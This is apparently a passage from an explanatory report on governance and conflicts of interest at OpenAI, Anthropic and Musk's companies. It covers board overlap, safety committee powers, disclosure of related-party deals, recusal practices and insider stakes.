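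The endowment probably wouldn't tempt the directors strongly, because they don't own it and the foundation is nowhere near running out of money. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. At that rate of spending, the foundation has little need for another $26 billion. The temptation would grow if it started to spend on the scale of its assets, as its critics want.

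Tax law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to spend more. The Times notes that it is not a private foundation, so the payout rule and the limit on business holdings for private foundations do not apply. The payout rule would require it to spend about $8.4 billion a year on assets of $167 billion.

The warrant creates a different incentive. It gives the foundation significantly more stock if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the amount grows as the price rises further. Judging by the value of the foundation's shares, the price has roughly doubled since October 2025, so it would still have to rise about fivefold from its current level. Because the warrant pays out only if OpenAI is enormously successful, it makes risky decisions more attractive. The 15-year wait partly offsets this, since a company that causes a disaster in year five is unlikely to be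 worth much in year 15.

The foundation's staff also have ties to the company. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience work, which covers model safety and the protection of young users. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs its work with civil society groups. They know the technology and the company well, but a researcher who wants to study how ChatGPT harms teenagers might have to ask an OpenAI co-founder for funding.

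### Two boards, mostly the same people

The foundation has eleven directors, and OpenAI describes all of them except Altman as independent. OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was that every foundation director except Kolter would also sit on the company's board, "to avoid fragmented governance".

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, becoming the second foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. That leaves up to nine people on both boards.

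Suppose Kolter and Christiano conclude that the company's board is ignoring a serious danger and want the foundation to replace it. They need six votes out of eleven, so four of the other nine directors must agree. If all nine also sit on the company's board, those four would have to vote that their own board has failed, and perhaps give up their seats.

The committee can halt a release without going through any of this, which makes it a better safeguard than the power to replace directors. But boards normally choose the members of their committees. The California agreement protects the committee's powers and keeps its chair off the company's board, but it doesn't specify who the other members should be. A foundation board that disliked the committee's decisions might be able to appoint less cautious members instead of weakening the committee.

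Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording is slightly different, calling for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, and OpenAI has not announced that anyone did. California may read the word more loosely, and a new director with no history on the company's board is arguably more independent than one who has just left it.

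Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that there is a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining is not an endorsement, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

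He also has a conflict of interest because he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps his new role from influencing the government's tests, but it also means the center loses one of its most experienced evaluators.

Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. This training helps directors who have misunderstood a duty more than those who understand both duties but would rather not choose between them.

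### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general to stop it. In *An Open Letter*, the coalition argued that the nonprofit had a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In a later letter about the revised plan, it objected that a nonprofit that controlled the company only as a shareholder would have less power than one that managed it directly. It added that because the attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit, they could not oversee any power the nonprofit lost.

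The final terms partly address this. The mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases go well beyond a controlling shareholder's usual powers. The agreement is also a contract that California can enforce in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone. The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors, and must pay for any experts the state hires to review the plan.

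The coalition's first objection still holds for decisions outside safety, where the company's directors may now consider shareholders' returns. Previously, the charter would have had to come first in a dispute over prices or advertising.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a broader complaint, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The directors tried to do that when they dismissed Altman, but they failed, and most of them have left. The foundation has gained clearer legal powers since then. To rebut Weissman, it would need to use one of them against the company's commercial interest without the decision being reversed.

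OpenAI defends the design by arguing that the foundation's stake lets the public share in the company's success, and that having directors in common keeps the mission and the business aligned. The second argument has some merit, because a separate board of part-time outsiders might know too little to challenge the managers, and in 2023 a split between the nonprofit's directors and the people who ran the business nearly destroyed the company. Still, a board that oversees a company is supposed to disagree with it sometimes, and an absence of splits may only mean that nobody has objected.

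Brian Mittendorf, the Ohio State accounting professor who also commented on Anthropic's fund, told WTOP News that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thinks it is just as important to ask whether the product serves humanity. A foundation could give away $25 billion well and still fail at its main job of controlling the company that earned the money.

### The comparison with Anthropic

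The two companies have given the power to choose directors to bodies with very different interests.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All of them | Three of seven, and a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Stake in the company's value | About 21–22%, plus a warrant | None |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | Up to nine of 11 | None |
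| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can enforce the arrangement | Two state attorneys general | The company and some groups of shareholders |

Legal scholars have been cautious about both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, says Altman returned because of Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace, and suggests that the company had already drifted far from its original commitments. It leaves open whether Anthropic will do better. The chapter appeared before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing, but its point about drift applies to both companies, as does Weiss's warning about outsiders without leverage.

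Anthropic's trustees have less reason than the directors of OpenAI's foundation to want a high share price, and they don't sit on the board they have to judge. OpenAI's foundation has more formal power. Nobody can take away its right to appoint OpenAI's directors without its consent, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to overrule their trust. Public officials can also go to court if the foundation gives its power away.

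OpenAI could remove much of its conflict of interest without weakening the foundation's control, because that control depends on the Class N stock, not the size of the foundation's stake. The foundation could move its other shares and the warrant to a separate charity with different directors, who would make the grants and could worry about the share price. The foundation would keep the Class N stock, the safety committee and enough cash to pay its staff. Nobody at OpenAI has proposed this, perhaps partly because the foundation's directors would lose the prestige of running the country's largest charity.

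A stock market listing would make the change easier, since the shares would have a public price and ready buyers. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June. The company has since postponed the listing, which Interfax-Ukraine expects in 2027.

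## Recusal, disclosure and review of deals with insiders

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its directors, officers or large shareholders, or one of their close relatives. These deals are legal, and some are good for the company, but the insider has a separate interest in them. The usual safeguard is to keep the insider out of the board's decision on the deal and then disclose it publicly.

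### One conflicted decision, step by step

Suppose an AI company's chief executive owns a third of a power company but no shares in the AI company. If the AI company overpays for electricity by $100 million, he gains about $33 million and loses nothing.

A director with an interest in a deal should first tell the board what he and his relatives own. Large companies commonly ask directors and officers for this information every year, so the company's lawyers should already have it. The director leaves the meeting before the discussion begins, because colleagues speak less freely in front of him, and he doesn't argue for the deal in private either. The directors with no interest in the deal compare its terms with other offers and may hire their own adviser. The minutes record who left, what the others knew and why they agreed. A listed company then discloses the deal publicly.

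Negotiation is a weak point because the negotiators usually report to the chief executive. They know which result he wants even if he never mentions it. Recusal also has to continue after the signing. If the power company delivers two years late, someone must decide whether to demand compensation, and that decision may never reach the board.

### Delaware's protection for approved deals

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects deals that disinterested directors approve. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, the protection requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors. Before the 2025 amendments, a company that wanted the strongest protection for a deal with a controlling shareholder needed the approval of both an independent committee and the other shareholders. Either one is now enough, unless the deal would take the company private. Founder LLC, which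 casts 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, is probably a controlling shareholder under this law. If Anthropic paid the founders to give up that voting power, a committee of two disinterested directors could secure the protection without public shareholders' approval.

Review by directors works badly when they owe their seats to the person whose deal they are reviewing. Tesla's 2018 pay package for Elon Musk, worth up to about $56 billion, is a well-known example. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled it because she found that Musk controlled the process and that the directors had barely bargained with him. Some directors were his friends or had become rich through his companies. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the package, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

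A similar case would probably be harder for a plaintiff to win today, because the amended law generally presumes that independent directors are disinterested, even if an interested person nominated them. This presumption makes some sense, since nearly every director owes their seat to someone. But a director who expects the founder to decide on their reappointment has a reason to side with the founder, and a plaintiff can rarely prove that this affected a vote.

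### What a listed company must publish

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and their immediate families. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of the deal and of that person's interest in it. It must also describe its procedure for reviewing such deals and identify any that did not go through it. A company's first prospectus must cover about three years of such deals.

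Because of the word "voting", the rule may not cover Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic, however large, since both companies hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. The public can still read some of these contracts because Anthropic had to file its most important ones with the prospectus. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Large parts are blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets linked to Google's funding. The SEC allows this for terms that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

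Even so, the unredacted parts let an analyst compare the interest rate with what other lenders charge. Broadcom, a chip supplier that also owns Anthropic stock, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for equipment. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic drew the full amount, a year's interest would be about $3.9 billion.

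### Who counts as independent

Nasdaq requires a company's audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review related-party deals. Anthropic's exemption for its nominating committee, described in a Reuters report carried by KSL, does not remove this requirement.

Nasdaq's test of director independence is generous, because its $120,000 limit on a director's pay from the company excludes board fees. Under a policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, outside directors receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 in stock. Financial Express reports that committee chairs receive another $30,000. A chair can therefore earn $455,000 a year and still count as independent. That much pay might matter to a retired professor, though hardly to someone as wealthy as Reed Hastings.

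Nasdaq's limit on payments between the company and a business that the director runs is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue, whichever is greater. According to Rijo, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the limit on payments to it for the full year must be above $815 million. Novartis could therefore spend $800 million on Claude, and its chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, would still pass this test as an Anthropic director. The board must also consider whether a relationship would interfere with a director's judgement, but it decides this about its own members.

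### Sam Altman's other companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received no OpenAI shares in the 2025 restructuring, but he has invested in hundreds of other companies, some of which sell to OpenAI or buy from it. His position is therefore similar to that of the executive in the electricity example.

In 2019, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to spend $51 million on chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. OpenAI has since signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, another chip company that he backed early. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that he co-founded.

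OpenAI's May 2024 deal with Reddit is the most visible example of recusal. OpenAI paid to use Reddit posts in its products when Altman and entities tied to him owned nearly 9% of Reddit. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that he was a shareholder, and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This was more than a private company had to reveal. But the chief operating officer reported to Altman, and the companies didn't publish the price, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's description of the procedure.

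Energy is a harder case. Altman put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants, and chaired its board. When OpenAI and Helion discussed a supply deal in 2024, he reportedly recused himself from the talks. He stepped down as Helion's chair in March 2026 as the companies explored working together on a large scale. Leaving the board ended his duty to Helion but not his financial interest in it. He had stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear fission company, a year earlier for a similar reason.

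OpenAI's board has defended these arrangements. After an outside law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal, the directors announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, later said that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments. Taylor also has a conflict of interest, because he runs Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models to build customer-service software. He has promised to recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlap.

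The directors who dismissed Altman described him as less open. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that he hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that he held the fund only as a temporary legal arrangement and had no financial interest in it. Ownership passed to someone else that year. Even if he stood to gain nothing, directors who didn't know about his role couldn't consider whether it created a conflict.

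### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. Evidence at the spring 2026 trial in Oakland, California, included information that OpenAI had never had to publish.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the $852 billion at which investors had just valued it. If he has kept the same shares, they would be worth about $44 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's 2019 rule was meant to keep directors with such stakes out of some votes, but the public had no way to know how much money was at risk in any of those votes.

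The court papers also contained Brockman's private diary. In 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is good evidence that he was thinking about his own wealth, but weaker evidence that wealth decided the matter. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were offering, and he could have wanted the company both to succeed and to make him rich.

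According to an exhibit, Altman held shares worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, with most of that value in Helion. The figure is the value of his shares, not what he gained from the companies' business with OpenAI, and no one showed that OpenAI had overpaid any of them.

Musk had his own interests in the case. He runs xAI, a competitor that stood to benefit if the court weakened OpenAI, and in 2017 he had sought majority ownership of the proposed for-profit company. In May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The trial therefore never settled whether personal gain had led OpenAI's founders to betray its charitable purpose.

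### A brother, a sister and a husband at Anthropic

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, reporting to her brother Dario, and also chairs the board that supervises him. If the directors had to decide his pay or dismissal, both siblings should leave the meeting. Of the six directors in office in early October 2026, four would remain, and three of them would have to agree.

Outsiders can use the company's pay figures to check one part of this relationship. In 2025, Dario Amodei received $17.96 million and Daniela Amodei $16.41 million. Financial Express reports that their salaries, stock units and options had the same value, and that each received $1.15 million from a share buyback. Higher security costs and private flights explain nearly all of the difference. The siblings were evidently treated alike, but that doesn't show whether the packages were reasonable. Dario Amodei received his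 stock awards on 12 June 2025, when the board had five members. If the siblings recused themselves, only Jay Kreps, Yasmin Razavi and Reed Hastings could approve the awards, and Hastings had joined two weeks earlier.

It is now clearer who reviews pay decisions, because Narasimhan chairs an independent compensation committee. Contracts with a founder's other business would be harder to review. All seven founders work at the company, and Wang and colleagues write that some of them met more than a decade ago. An employee negotiating with one founder would probably report to another.

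Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and helped write its safety policy. The SEC's rule covers spouses, so Anthropic must disclose his employment if it pays him more than $120,000 a year. Her reported shareholding includes his stock options and stock units, according to Financial Express. In his writing, Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage and the financial interest that comes with it.

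The couple's shares give Karnofsky a reason to prefer a safety policy that doesn't slow the company down. The other founders have roughly the same reason, so taking him off the work would leave the policy to people with similar interests. Even if his wife, company president Daniela Amodei, stays out of decisions about his pay and promotion, a junior colleague may hesitate to say that his policy is weak. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose staff recommend grants to groups that criticise his employer.

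The related-party section of the prospectus can reveal deals with insiders, such as a share purchase by Narasimhan. Bodhi LLC, which he owns with his wife, bought 16,977 preferred shares for $9,999,614, according to Financial Express. Adjusted for a later ten-for-one split, that is 169,770 shares at $58.90 each, the price investors paid in the May 2026 funding round. He had joined the board in April, so he was probably already a director when he bought them. At the $83 offer price, the shares were worth $14.1 million, a gain of about 41% in six months.

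The matching price suggests that the company gave him no discount. He may still have benefited from access, since many investors wanted shares in that round and couldn't get them. He now chairs the committee that sets the company's executive pay, though there is no sign that the purchase was a reward.

The ownership table can also understate an interest. It lists no shares for Razavi because she disclaims ownership of those held by the funds of her firm, Spark Capital. Her main interest in the company is through these funds, and she is a managing member of the entities that control several of them.

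Anthropic has built an automatic form of recusal into its shares. According to Rijo, employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock, which carries votes on certain special matters. Nobody has to notice the conflict or persuade the person to step aside. The rule works because a job at a rival is easy to identify, unlike a friendship or a hope of future business.

### Musk's departure from OpenAI

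Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI's announcement said that Tesla, his electric car company, was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The conflict had already arisen in 2017, when Tesla hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI while Musk was an OpenAI director. The announcement did not mention a dispute over control, in which Musk had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and the other founders had refused.

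Musk's duties as a director ended when he resigned, but he kept a personal connection to the board. Shivon Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company, Neuralink, was an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023. She had twins with Musk in 2021, which became public only in July 2022. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month she left the board.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Musk is often on both sides of a deal at his own companies. Suppose he owns 15% of Tesla and half of xAI. If Tesla buys new xAI shares for $100 million more than they are worth, he loses about $15 million through Tesla and gains close to $50 million through xAI.

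Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016, for about $2.6 billion in stock, tested the usual safeguards. Musk chaired both companies and was the largest shareholder of each, and his cousins ran SolarCity. He stayed out of some board votes, and Tesla's other shareholders approved the deal by a wide margin. Shareholders still sued, and in 2022 the judge found that Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, but that the price was fair, so he owed nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023. The other directors had settled for $60 million, which insurers paid.

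Some of the most important decisions involving xAI weren't deals. In 2024, CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He may have been right, but Tesla's board had no contract to review. A Cleveland pension fund and other Tesla shareholders sued that June, alleging that he had started a rival AI company and diverted staff and resources to it.

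Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, but more than 470 million shares abstained, and Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla announced an investment of about $2 billion, saying it had bought on the same terms as other investors. Matching terms are some protection, as they were in Narasimhan's case, but they are not evidence that Tesla needed to invest in xAI.

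SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced days later that it was buying xAI in exchange for stock. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was worth only $200 billion, their fifth was worth $240 billion, and SpaceX's existing shareholders had given them $40 billion. Musk owned large parts of both companies, so much of any error in the valuations would have cancelled out for him, but not for an investor who owned only SpaceX. Neither company was listed at the time, so neither had to publish how its directors settled on the price.

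xAI had merged in a similar way with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. He controlled both, and the companies set their own values for the exchange, $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X.

### What outsiders can check

Tesla and SpaceX are now both listed, so they have to disclose new deals with each other if Musk has a material interest in them. Tesla has reported, for example, that it sold xAI about $430 million of large batteries in 2025. Outsiders can track deals among Musk's companies fairly well, but stopping a bad one is much harder. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law now lets a company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3%, which is $30 billion of stock if the company is worth $1 trillion.

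At Anthropic, which is still incorporated in Delaware, a shareholder with a single share can bring such a suit over a self-interested deal if they owned the share when the deal was made. The $2 million minimum applies only to suits about how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Shareholders with a proper reason can also ask to see board minutes and the questionnaires in which directors declare their interests. But Delaware's 2025 amendments generally exclude emails from these requests, and emails are more likely than minutes to show that a director left the meeting and then lobbied colleagues in private.

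OpenAI is the hardest of the three to check. Because it has no listed shares, it doesn't have to disclose Altman's investments, Brockman's stake or its deals with either man's companies. The foundation's tax return covers some dealings with insiders, but mainly those of the foundation itself. OpenAI once told the tax authorities that it would give the public its conflict-of-interest policy on request. Wired asked for the policy and other documents, and reported in January 2024 that the company had declined.

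| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Tesla and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | Postponed | November 2026 | Both listed |
| Insiders' stakes | Mostly from court evidence and press reports | Published | Published |
| Deals with insiders | No general duty to publish | Published above $120,000 | Published above $120,000 |
| Main weakness in the review | Outsiders can't see the policy or most of the terms | Managers and founders have close ties | Musk is often on both sides |
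| Who can sue over an insider deal | The company's private shareholders; state officials, where the charity is harmed | Any shareholder who owned stock at the time | At Tesla, holders of 3% |

An OpenAI listing would change the first three rows. The prospectus would have to cover roughly three years of related-party deals. If the company listed in 2027, investors could expect it to include the Cerebras contract, the Merge Labs investment and any agreement with Helion, where Altman's interest was material. The 2019 agreement with Rain would be too old to appear.
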